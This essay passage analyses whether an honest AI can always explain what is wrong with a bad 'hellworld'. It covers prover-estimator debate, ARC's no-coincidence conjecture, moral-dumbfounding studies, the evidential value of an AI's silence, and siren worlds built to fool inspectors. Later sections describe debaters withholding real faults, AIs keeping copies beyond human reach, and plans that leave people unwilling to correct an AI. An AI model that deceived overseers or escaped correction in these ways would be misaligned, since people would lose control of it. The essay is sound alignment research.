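The defender of W could present a million-step argument that life there is wonderful. A might know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the bad step. A could still say "They are never free", just as the honest debater can still say that RSA-2048 is not prime. An obfuscated argument prevents A from refuting its opponent in a way the judge can follow, so A can state the violation but can't demonstrate it.

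Barnes and Christiano also describe a problem that does affect statements. They distinguish between knowing something by reasoning step by step and knowing it by generalising from experience. An expert can be justified in being 90 percent confident of something without being able to set out an argument that a layperson could check. She may rely on concepts that took her years to learn, and trust them because they have worked before. If A condemned W on such an intuition, it might be unable to explain its verdict. Armstrong rules this out by assuming that A can trace its verdict back through the value-fixing procedure. An AI that had learned to recognise bad worlds from examples might not be able to do that.

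### Betting on where the mistake is

One way around obfuscation is to have the debaters write out their arguments in full. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that an honest AI can win with a polynomial amount of work, even if its opponent does exponentially more. But someone has to produce the complete argument in a form people can judge, and it may be impractically long.

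*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which most of the argument is never written out. One AI, the prover, makes a claim and divides it into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each smaller claim is to be true and how their truth is connected, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach a question that a human can answer.

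Suppose the prover says that W is a good world because each of its 100 regions is fine, but one region is terrible and neither AI can tell which. In an ordinary debate, the estimator would have to choose a region to challenge and would be wrong 99 times out of 100. In this scheme, it says that exactly one region is bad and gives each a 1 percent chance, so the prover's main claim is false. To gain anything, the prover must show that one of these estimates is mistaken. It can pick a region that turns out to be fine, but that estimate was off by only one percentage point, so the reward, which is proportional to the error, is small. Hiding the flaw among more regions makes it harder to find but also reduces the reward.

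An honest prover can do much better. If the estimator denies a true claim, its estimates must conflict either with one another along the way or with the human's answer at the end. The prover knows the truth about every smaller claim, so it can trace the error through them until a conflict appears. Because the rewards grow each round, the prover gains more when the error is exposed than it lost in all the earlier rounds.

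Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can match any dishonest prover, on average, with only moderately more computing power. The honest prover can win only if it knows the answer to every smaller claim that could come up and its argument is stable, which means that small errors in the smaller claims cannot have a large effect on the conclusion. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, so a lower ρ is better.

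One of their examples is the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective, when two-thirds of them did. The claim fails if a quarter of the favourable studies are worthless. If each favourable study has a 1 in 4 chance of being worthless, and exactly a quarter of them always are, the claim is certain to fail. The probability of failure rises from 1/4 for each study to 1 for the claim, so ρ is 4.

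The odd-number rule is far less stable. Each step divides a list of features in two, and an error about either half reverses the answer, so ρ is 2. This is lower than 4, but its effect multiplies over 40 rounds. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the number of debates needed before training has a useful signal can be on the order of ρ raised to the number of rounds. For the odd-number rule that is 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, which is no better than checking every feature. Dividing the list into more parts would reduce the number of rounds but greatly increase the estimator's work, which includes a factor of 2³𐞥, where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. This factor is about a billion for ten claims and about a billion billion for 20.

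The paper's July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. Despite the title, the researchers claim only to mitigate obfuscation. Their guarantees hold on average, not for every question, and the researchers list systematic errors by the human judge as an unsolved problem.

The prover loses if the only sound argument for a true claim is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety. That description is right if the prover has to show that W is good, because people will then reject some worlds they could have accepted. It would be wrong if A had to show that W is terrible, because people might then have no proven objection to a hellworld.

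### Whether surprising facts have reasons

Some mathematicians expect any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics to have an explanation, even if nobody has found it. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, calls this the no-coincidence principle. For example, nobody has proved that every digit appears equally often in π, but if 3 made up 11 percent of the digits instead of 10, mathematicians would expect there to be an explanation.

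The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. Such a circuit takes a string of bits and returns a string of the same length, and each output comes from exactly one input. If the strings have 30 bits, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each of those inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ended in ten zeros, so there should be about 1,024 such cases. The chance of finding none is less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴.

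Some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in ten zeros into an output ending in ten ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some structure that explains it, and that someone could describe this structure briefly enough for a computer to check. A single program would check all circuits. It would accept any circuit with the property when given the right description, which could be at most polynomially longer than the circuit. For 99 percent of random circuits, the program would reject every description.

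The description doesn't have to be a proof, because the program can sometimes accept a circuit that lacks the property, as long as this is rare. If it had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. Allowing rare mistakes makes the conjecture much weaker and easier to believe.

The property resembles "Nobody in W is ever free." Each is a claim that something never happens in a set of cases too large to check, and a single counterexample would refute it. If the conjecture is true, a sufficiently surprising claim of this kind has a short explanation, even though no single example can prove it. This is the closest formal result to the summarisability thesis, but it differs from the thesis in three ways.

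A hellworld may not be surprising. Under the odd-number rule, half of all worlds are bad, so finding a bad one is no coincidence. A siren world, which delights everyone who inspects it but is terrible everywhere they don't look, would be a striking coincidence if nobody had designed it. We can fully explain this by saying that someone arranged everything the inspectors would look at, but we still wouldn't know what is wrong with the rest of the world.

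The Alignment Research Center wants computers to use these explanations for tasks such as detecting when a neural network is behaving abnormally. It does not try to make them understandable to humans, and thinks it is unsafe to assume that the structures that matter for safety will be understandable. A description could satisfy the conjecture even if a person would need many lifetimes to read it.

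Nobody knows whether the conjecture is true. The Center says that some researchers share the intuition behind it and others don't, and that a refutation might make the Center lose faith that neural networks can be explained. It has since reorganised its research around a more concrete aim, which Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes as understanding a network's outputs better than is possible by running it on random inputs. The Center also suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because it seems impossible to rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. People could then be right that surprising facts have explanations without being able to prove it.

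### People who cannot say why

Nobody has tested the summarisability thesis, since that would require a hellworld and an honest AI that understood it. Experiments have tested parts of the problem, such as whether people or machines can detect a fault they can't put into words, and whether argument can help a judge see a fault she would have missed.

Avturchin's remark about bad art describes something that psychologists have tried to produce. *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) reports a study in which students at the University of Virginia responded to stories and requests designed to seem wrong without being harmful. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, one story involved cannibalism and another involved sex between an adult brother and sister. The experimenters also asked the students to drink juice that a sterilised cockroach had been dipped in, and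 to sign away their souls. For comparison, the students considered whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife, which the researchers expected them to reason about normally.

The siblings in the story have sex once, use contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer challenged each reason the students gave for disapproving. At the start, 20 percent said the siblings' behaviour was acceptable, and by the end 32 percent did. Many of the rest said something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." The researchers called this moral dumbfounding, and took it as evidence that people judge by intuition and look for reasons afterwards. Haidt and Björklund later described a follow-up in which half the participants did an attention task at the same time. The task made dumbfounding more common but did not change people's judgements.

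The original study had only 30 participants and never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) offered a simpler explanation, that people didn't believe the story. They thought the siblings would probably damage their relationship, whatever the interviewer said. Once the interviewer had dismissed this reason, repeating it would have seemed rude or slow-witted.

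Royzman and colleagues set a stricter standard for dumbfounding. In their example, a woman refuses a colleague's gift of tuna because fishing for it may have killed dolphins. He assures her that this species doesn't swim with dolphins, but she still refuses because it "just doesn't feel right". She counts as dumbfounded only if she believes him and has no other reason to refuse, such as a rule against accepting gifts at work. In three studies, the researchers found that people tended not to believe the siblings' behaviour was harmless. They could manoeuvre people into appearing dumbfounded, but these people later took back what they had said. After accounting for people's beliefs about harm and their principles, the researchers estimated the true rate of dumbfounding at about zero.

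McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, dispute that estimate. Royzman's group had excluded anyone who endorsed a reason the researchers suggested. McHugh and colleagues say that this wrongly excluded people about half the time, and that their own stricter test for having a reason wrongly excluded fewer than 10 percent. With that test, they still found some people who condemned the siblings' behaviour without a reason based on harm or on a rule. They conservatively count people as dumbfounded only if they choose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason." They accept that dumbfounding may be less common than the original study suggested.

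People probably sometimes condemn things without being able to say why, but nobody has established how often. This does not count against Armstrong's thesis, because A would be in the position of the psychologists, not the students. McHugh and colleagues suggest that people learn to classify some things as wrong through repetition, and that they rarely discuss the reasons if the subject is taboo. If so, A could tell a dumbfounded listener, "You learned to condemn this from the way everyone around you reacted, and nobody ever gave you a reason." This provenance account might well persuade her that she has no objection after all.

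Royzman's criticism also applies to thought experiments about hellworlds. If a researcher asked people about the world without grief, some would condemn it because they didn't believe that everyone there was really content. Their answers would be weak evidence of whether they valued grief.

Whether people can give reasons also depends on what they are asked. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were more likely to be dumbfounded about a harmless but offensive act than about a harmful one. But they were much better at justifying their view of the person who had done the offensive act, partly because such an act seems to reveal a lot about someone's character. Similarly, a listener who can't say what is wrong with the customs in W may be able to say what is wrong with people who would follow them. A could ask her about those people before concluding that she has no reason to give.

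### Critiques and debates by language models

Language models may also detect more than they report. For the 2022 paper *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. The researchers also compared how well the models could recognise a poor answer with how well they could point out what was wrong with it. They concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they cannot or do not express in a critique.

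It matters a great deal for Armstrong's thesis whether such a model can't express what it knows or merely doesn't. If it merely doesn't, better training might close the gap between what it knows and what it says, and A would have no such gap because it wants its listeners to understand. If it can't, something in how the model represents the flaw can't be put into words, which the thesis says could never be wholly true of what is wrong with a hellworld. The models of 2022 are also far weaker than current ones, and a poor summary is much simpler to criticise than a world.

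The evidence on debate is somewhat encouraging. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people debated difficult questions about a text that the judge had not read, and could show the judge short quotations from it. Judges chose the right answer 84 percent of the time after a debate, and 74 percent of the time when they instead heard from a single adviser, who argued for the right answer in half the cases. But the judge could have understood every text if she had read it, so the experiment tested whether argument can make up for limited time, not for missing concepts or unfamiliar values.

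*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) studies the judge's weaknesses by separating what an AI debater argues from how it argues. One set of instructions fixes the evidence, the accusation and the conclusion, and another controls only how the debater connects them. If changing the second set alone changes a judge's decision, the difference must come from the presentation. Even with a true and complete case against W, A might lose to an opponent whose case was worse but whose presentation better suited the judge's biases.

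## What to conclude when an honest AI raises no objection

Suppose people show A a proposed world, W, and A raises no objection. Even if the summarisability thesis is true, W could be a hellworld, because A may have overlooked the fault. If the thesis is false, A may instead know about the fault but have nothing useful to say about it.

People can detect this last case by asking the AI whether W is terrible, because an honest AI that knows it is will say so even if it can't explain why. Armstrong asked whether a world is automatically not a hellworld if no honest AI can describe how it might be one, but people who have A can decide about W without settling that question. They should also ask how closely A has looked, since "I found nothing wrong" is weak evidence if A has examined only one city in ten thousand.

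An honest AI's silence is also weak evidence that a world is good unless the AI cares about the right things. In Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem*, an AI shows him pictures of two possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one, a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country. He would prefer the other world, but he probably won't notice the difference unless the AI already thinks it is important enough to point out.

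### How much silence is worth

Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed worlds are hellworlds. If A finds no objection to 5 percent of the hellworlds and 60 percent of the acceptable worlds, then 5 hellworlds and 540 acceptable worlds pass. If W is one of these 545, the chance that it is a hellworld is 5/545, or about 0.9 percent.

An objection would be weaker evidence. A objects to 95 hellworlds and 360 acceptable worlds, so a world A objects to has about a 21 percent chance of being a hellworld. A's objections are still useful, but most of the worlds people would reject because of them are acceptable.

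Whether 0.9 percent is low enough depends on the stakes. The worlds that pass include 108 acceptable ones for every hellworld. Someone maximizing expected value should therefore reject even a world that passes if the loss from a hellworld would be more than 108 times the gain from an acceptable world.

All of this assumes that nobody chose the hellworlds with A in mind. Suppose instead that someone picked all 100 because A finds no objection to them. They all pass, along with the same 540 acceptable worlds, so the chance that W is a hellworld is 100/640, or about 16 percent. This is higher than the 10 percent that people started with, because a hellworld in this pool is more likely to pass than an acceptable world is. Hearing no objection should therefore make people more worried.

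Discarding the worlds that A objects to doesn't cause this problem. If someone draws worlds at random from the original 1,000 and shows people the first one that passes, the risk is still 0.9 percent. The risk rises only if the way of choosing among the worlds that pass favours hellworlds.

### Searching through very many worlds

A search can favour hellworlds even if nobody intends it to. When Armstrong introduced siren worlds in 2014, he first described an evil AI designing them, but he pointed out that they don't need a designer. Siren worlds are among the possible worlds, so people who search every possible world for the one that best passes their inspection will eventually reach a siren world. They may also find what he called a marketing world, which has no deliberately hidden evil but is so optimised to impress inspectors that it may well be terrible in other respects.

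We should expect the best-looking world to be worse than average if faking a high score is easier than earning one, as it seems to be here. Armstrong argues for this with a contest between two superintelligences. One looks after people who are happy and whom it does not aggressively compel. The other has humanlike puppets that it can make do, or appear to feel, anything. The puppets will probably do better on whatever test of happiness an outsider applies, because happy people don't spend all day demonstrating that they are happy. A commenter who questioned the conclusion was right that it doesn't follow for every imperfect test. The world that scores highest is probably not the best one, but it might be no worse than any other world that passes.

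Armstrong used hypothetical frequencies to show how the length of a search matters. Suppose 1 world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and 1 in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world. People draw worlds at random and choose the one that ranks highest, which will be a siren or marketing world if they have drawn one. He suggested drawing 10¹⁰¹ or 10¹⁰² worlds. With 10¹⁰² draws, they can expect about 100 acceptable worlds and have only a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of drawing a siren or marketing world. With 10¹²¹ draws, they can expect about ten siren or marketing worlds and have a 99.995 percent chance of choosing one.

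A can make a longer search safe, up to a point. If it catches all but one in a million of the dangerous worlds, people can draw a million times as many worlds at the same risk. But if A misses any dangerous worlds, a long enough search will find one of them.

A better method is to stop at the first world that passes, as a reader called Lumifer suggested and Armstrong agreed. With Armstrong's frequencies, the chance that this world is a siren or marketing world is about 1 in 10²⁰, however long the search takes. Armstrong also proposed considering only realistic worlds. If people face 25 important yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to switch on each of 25 very different AIs, there are only about 33.5 million possible outcomes. A set this small is unlikely to include a siren world, and because the decisions matter, at least one outcome will probably be acceptable. Armstrong adds the condition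 that none of those AIs is itself optimising to pass human inspection.

People who ask A about W should therefore also find out how W came to be proposed. A's lack of objection is much more reassuring if W was one of three plans from a committee than if it was the top result of an astronomically large search.

### The dispute over sceptical theism

Philosophers of religion have argued for decades about when failing to see a reason is evidence that there is none. William Rowe gave the example of a fawn that dies slowly after a forest fire. Nobody can think of a good that would justify God in permitting this, so Rowe concluded that the suffering was probably pointless. Rowe (2006) recalls that a reply to this argument significantly advanced the position now called sceptical theism.

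Wykstra (1984) gave the reply in *The humean obstacle to evidential arguments from suffering*. He argued that someone who sees no X may say that there appears to be no X only if she can reasonably believe that she would probably see an X if there were one. In a standard example, a doctor looks at a used needle and sees no virus on it, which gives him no reason to think the needle is clean. *Evidential Arguments from Evil* calls the crucial issue "seeability", meaning whether people in our position could see a good that justified the fawn's suffering.

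*Cornea and Inductive Evidence* (2009) objects that the principle is too strict, because it in effect requires evidence that would have been different if the conclusion were false. A woman who posted a letter last week has good reason to think it has arrived, even though she would have exactly the same evidence if the post office had lost it.

Bergmann (2001), in *Skeptical theism and Rowe's new evidential argument from evil*, defends a broader skeptical claim, that we have no good reason to think the possible goods we know of are representative of all possible goods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism*, Wykstra later called his early claim that evil provides no evidence for atheism "reckless". He now accepts that evil is some evidence for atheism, though not enough to justify believing it. Bergmann seems to hold that evil is no evidence for atheism at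 all.

Both views can be applied to the example of the 1,000 worlds. If A missed half of the hellworlds instead of 5 percent, its silence would reduce the risk only from 10 percent to 8.5 percent, so it would be slight evidence against a hellworld. Someone who reasoned like Bergmann would say that people have no idea how many hellworlds A would miss. It could be none or all 100, so the risk after A raised no objection could be anywhere from 0 to 16 percent, and people wouldn't know whether it had gone up or down.

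Humans could try to measure the AI's error rate by hiding faults in test worlds and counting how many it finds. But they can only plant faults they already understand. The AI might find all of these and still miss the kinds of fault nobody has thought of, so its error rate in the tests may not be representative of its error rate in hellworlds in general.

A's listeners are better placed than Rowe in some respects. Rowe had to rely on human faculties, and a God with reasons beyond human understanding might also have such reasons for keeping quiet. A knows far more than its listeners and wants them to understand, so they only have to ask whether A would see a fault, even one they could never see themselves.

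Another difference is that a hellworld has to violate human values, whereas a good that justified the fawn's suffering might have nothing to do with anything humans care about. Bergmann's doubt is therefore weaker for familiar values such as friendship and freedom, but stronger for extrapolated values, because the values people hold now may not be representative of the ones they would hold after a very long time.

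The comparison with Rowe becomes closer again if we stop assuming that A is honest. Anyone judging a real AI would have to consider whether it had its own reasons for saying nothing.

### When A objects to everything

An AI could avoid missing any hellworld by objecting to every world. Its objections would then carry no information, because a world would be exactly as likely to be a hellworld after an objection as before it.

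A conscientious AI could end up close to this. Suppose A checks W against 20 plausible formalisations of human values and objects if W fails any of them. If each formalisation wrongly rejects 10 percent of acceptable worlds, and these errors are independent, only 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, of acceptable worlds will pass all 20. Even if A objects to every hellworld, an objection raises the chance that a world is a hellworld only from 10 percent to about 11 percent.

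People who obeyed every such objection would reject almost everything, even leaving the world as it is, since A could find plenty of objections to that too. They have to live in some world, so when A objects to W, it needs to say how much worse W would be than whatever will happen if they turn W down.

Comparisons can also be easier than absolute judgements. A commenter on Demski's *The Pointers Problem* points out that someone choosing between two actions only needs to evaluate the parts of the world that the choice affects. He can care about the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai but leave her out of his decisions, because almost nothing he does will affect her in a way he can predict. Similarly, A can leave out everything that W and the alternative have in common, such as fatal accidents that happen in both. This saves a great deal of time if W is the present world with one new law, but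 very little if W is so strange that it has almost nothing in common with the alternative.

The objections also need weights. A might say, "Nineteen of the twenty formalisations rank W above the world you have now. The other ranks it far below, because it treats the loss of grief as a catastrophe." The listener learns much more from this than from a list of violations. But counting formalisations is a poor way to weigh them, since anyone could turn one into ten by making trivial changes. The weights have to come from the value-fixing procedure, so they depend on the same normative assumptions as the rest of its output.

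### Inexplicable heavenworlds

People could also make the opposite mistake and reject a world that is wonderful in ways they can't comprehend. Some people worry that anyone who judges possible futures by present human preferences will do this. Steiner (2022), in *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar*, replied that there are no indescribable heavenworlds. He argued that if a future is good, it is good for reasons that make sense to him, though perhaps only after some abstract thought or with the help of tools whose logic he can follow. If it still seems weird and bad after that, he wrote, "we probably just messed up".

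This is stronger than the mirror image of the summarisability thesis, because Armstrong requires only a partial account, while Steiner wants reasons that make sense to him, which is closer to a recognised account. A could tell Steiner that a world would satisfy a value he would acquire after a thousand years, and explain how he would acquire it. That would give him a partial account of why the world was good, but the world might still seem terrible to him.

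One reader called Steiner's view a gross overcorrection, because nobody has ethics figured out and people should expect to keep being surprised. In the reader's example, Alice wants as much fruit as possible until she learns to care whether it has worms in it. The later Alice will give up many wormy apples for a few clean ones, and the earlier Alice would think she was an idiot for doing so. The example shows that people can mistake an improvement for a loss, but not that the improvement can't be explained, since A could tell the earlier Alice that there are worms living in those apples.

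Another reader was confident that anything that seems clearly terrible now almost certainly is, and that strange cases mostly leave people unable to evaluate them but don't change people's real preferences. The first reader replied that this view required an astonishingly strong grasp of ethics, because it meant that 10,000 years of civilisation with advanced AI would reveal no significant flaw in what the second reader believes today.

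Steiner's practical advice can be right even if inexplicable heavenworlds exist. Suppose 100,000 worlds still seem terrible after every inspection, but 100 of them are wonderful. A recommends all 100, but also mistakenly recommends 1 percent of the others, or 999 worlds. A world that A recommends then has only about a 9 percent chance of being a heavenworld, so somebody has probably messed up. If A mistakenly recommended only one in a million of the others, the chance would be 99.9 percent, and people would have good reason to take its advice.

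Armstrong's reductio applies equally to good and bad worlds, because it relies only on the premise that human values derive from humans. In practice, though, an adversary has an obvious motive to make a hell look fine, while few designers would want to make a heaven look horrible. A third reader thought Steiner's claim was perhaps more plausible for heavens than for hells, because an extremely clever adversary might be deceiving the inspectors.

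As under the perfection rule, it is harder to prove that a world is good than that it is bad. But A can still say in a sentence what is good about a heavenworld, so this difference affects proofs much more than partial accounts. Creating a hellworld by mistake may also be worse than turning down a heavenworld, because people can often reconsider a heavenworld later but may be unable to leave a hellworld.

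### Whether trustworthy debate would be enough

Armstrong calls trustworthy debate "FAI complete", suggesting that people with a corrigible and trustworthy AI to argue against their plans could get everything they would want from a friendly AI. A friendly AI (FAI) is a powerful AI that acts in humanity's interests.

Avoiding hellworlds is easier than finding a very good world. An AI that only raises objections can tell people which proposals to discard, but if all 1,000 proposals are mediocre, people will end up with a mediocre world. If A also compares worlds, they can find the best of the 1,000 with a knockout tournament of 999 comparisons, provided that A's comparisons are consistent. Somebody still has to propose a very good world, which may be why Armstrong says only that people could "presumably" aim for heaven.

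If Armstrong is right that a trustworthy debater would be enough to solve the problem of friendly AI, we should expect one to be hard to build. A has to understand what matters to people before it can explain anything to them fairly, so most of the work of alignment goes into making A. Armstrong's scepticism about getting corrigible or trustworthy AIs fits this reading.

Demski is interested in training an AI to find objections. In *The Pointers Problem*, he says that if every bad proposal is open to an objection that people would accept, then debate is a good way to improve on unaided human judgement, because "it's the systematic unearthing of objections". People could then take it as a good sign if a debate ended with no objections, as long as the debaters had looked hard for them and had reason to voice any they found.

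*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* tries to provide that reason. Demski assumes that bad objections can also be defeated, as can bad replies to them, and so on. After each statement, the judge decides whether it seems to defeat the previous one. If it does, the speaker gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes neither gains nor loses points. If both debaters are honest and the proposal is good, the second debater concedes immediately, so people should hear no objection to a good world.

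However, humans may also hear no objection to a bad world. Suppose a debater sees a real fault in W and can convince the judge of it, but with probability q the opponent will then find a false rebuttal that works. If the debate stops there, speaking up earns 1 − 2q points on average, which is negative if q is above one half, so the debater does better by conceding. W would then escape criticism because it had a good false defence, and a hostile designer would propose worlds of this kind. This is the sort of selection that raised the risk from 10 to 16 percent.

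Demski recognises that honesty is only one of several stable patterns of play his game could settle into. After a discussion with a reader, he added a note conceding that he had given little argument for preferring this scoring system. He wrote that if a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, the judge cannot tell honest play from dishonest play. He would prefer to assume only that such replies are harder to find during training.

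He also quotes a warning from Vojtech Kovarik about a debater who notices a flaw that is fatal but hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 percent, but would have a 10 percent chance of confusing the judge. The debater will mention the flaw if confusing the judge leads to a draw, but will keep quiet if it makes both sides lose. A rule meant to encourage clear debates could therefore keep debaters from mentioning the faults that make an indescribable hellworld dangerous.

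Even a perfectly played debate might miss some of a world's faults. One commenter on Demski's *The Pointers Problem* suggested that an explainable fault should have a reasonably short proof, or at least an interactive one, which would put it within PSPACE, the class of questions that such a debate can settle. Another participant said that framing the hypothesis this way made it seem less likely to be true. People with enough time for philosophical reflection might eventually see that something is wrong with W because of important features that lie outside PSPACE, which no debate of a practical length could have shown them.

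### Plans that people could not correct

Armstrong thought that A could also always explain how a plan is incorrigible, given a definition of corrigibility. If a plan is corrigible whenever people can still switch the AI off, A can easily give a partial account of a violation, such as "After the fourth month, the system will have copies in places you can't reach."

That definition is too narrow, because a plan can leave the switch in place and make sure that nobody wants to use it. A better definition would require that people remain able to notice mistakes and willing to correct them, without anyone manipulating them. But it is hard to say what counts as manipulation without appealing to human values, so this definition brings back some of the difficulty of explaining hellworlds.

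A can still describe many of these plans without a complete theory of values. Suppose the plan for the world without grief includes a vote every ten years on whether to continue the treatment. The vote makes the plan look reversible, but after a few generations every voter will have had the treatment as an infant. A could tell people, "Your descendants will be able to stop this, but they won't see any reason to." This explains why the plan would be hard to correct, and a listener could accept the explanation before deciding whether grief is valuable.

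Corrigibility would also make trusting A's silence less dangerous. If the risk that W is a hellworld is 0.9 percent, but people would recognise and reverse nine out of ten such mistakes, the risk of a permanent hellworld is about 0.09 percent. The remaining tenth would include the worlds that look pleasant to everyone living in them, so a trial period might not expose every fault.

Objections to incorrigible plans also need to be comparative. Building a city makes it harder to put the city somewhere else, and even doing nothing lets some opportunities pass. If A objected whenever a plan made some future correction harder, it would object to every plan. So A has to say how much harder the plan would make correction, and whether another plan would leave people freer to change their minds.
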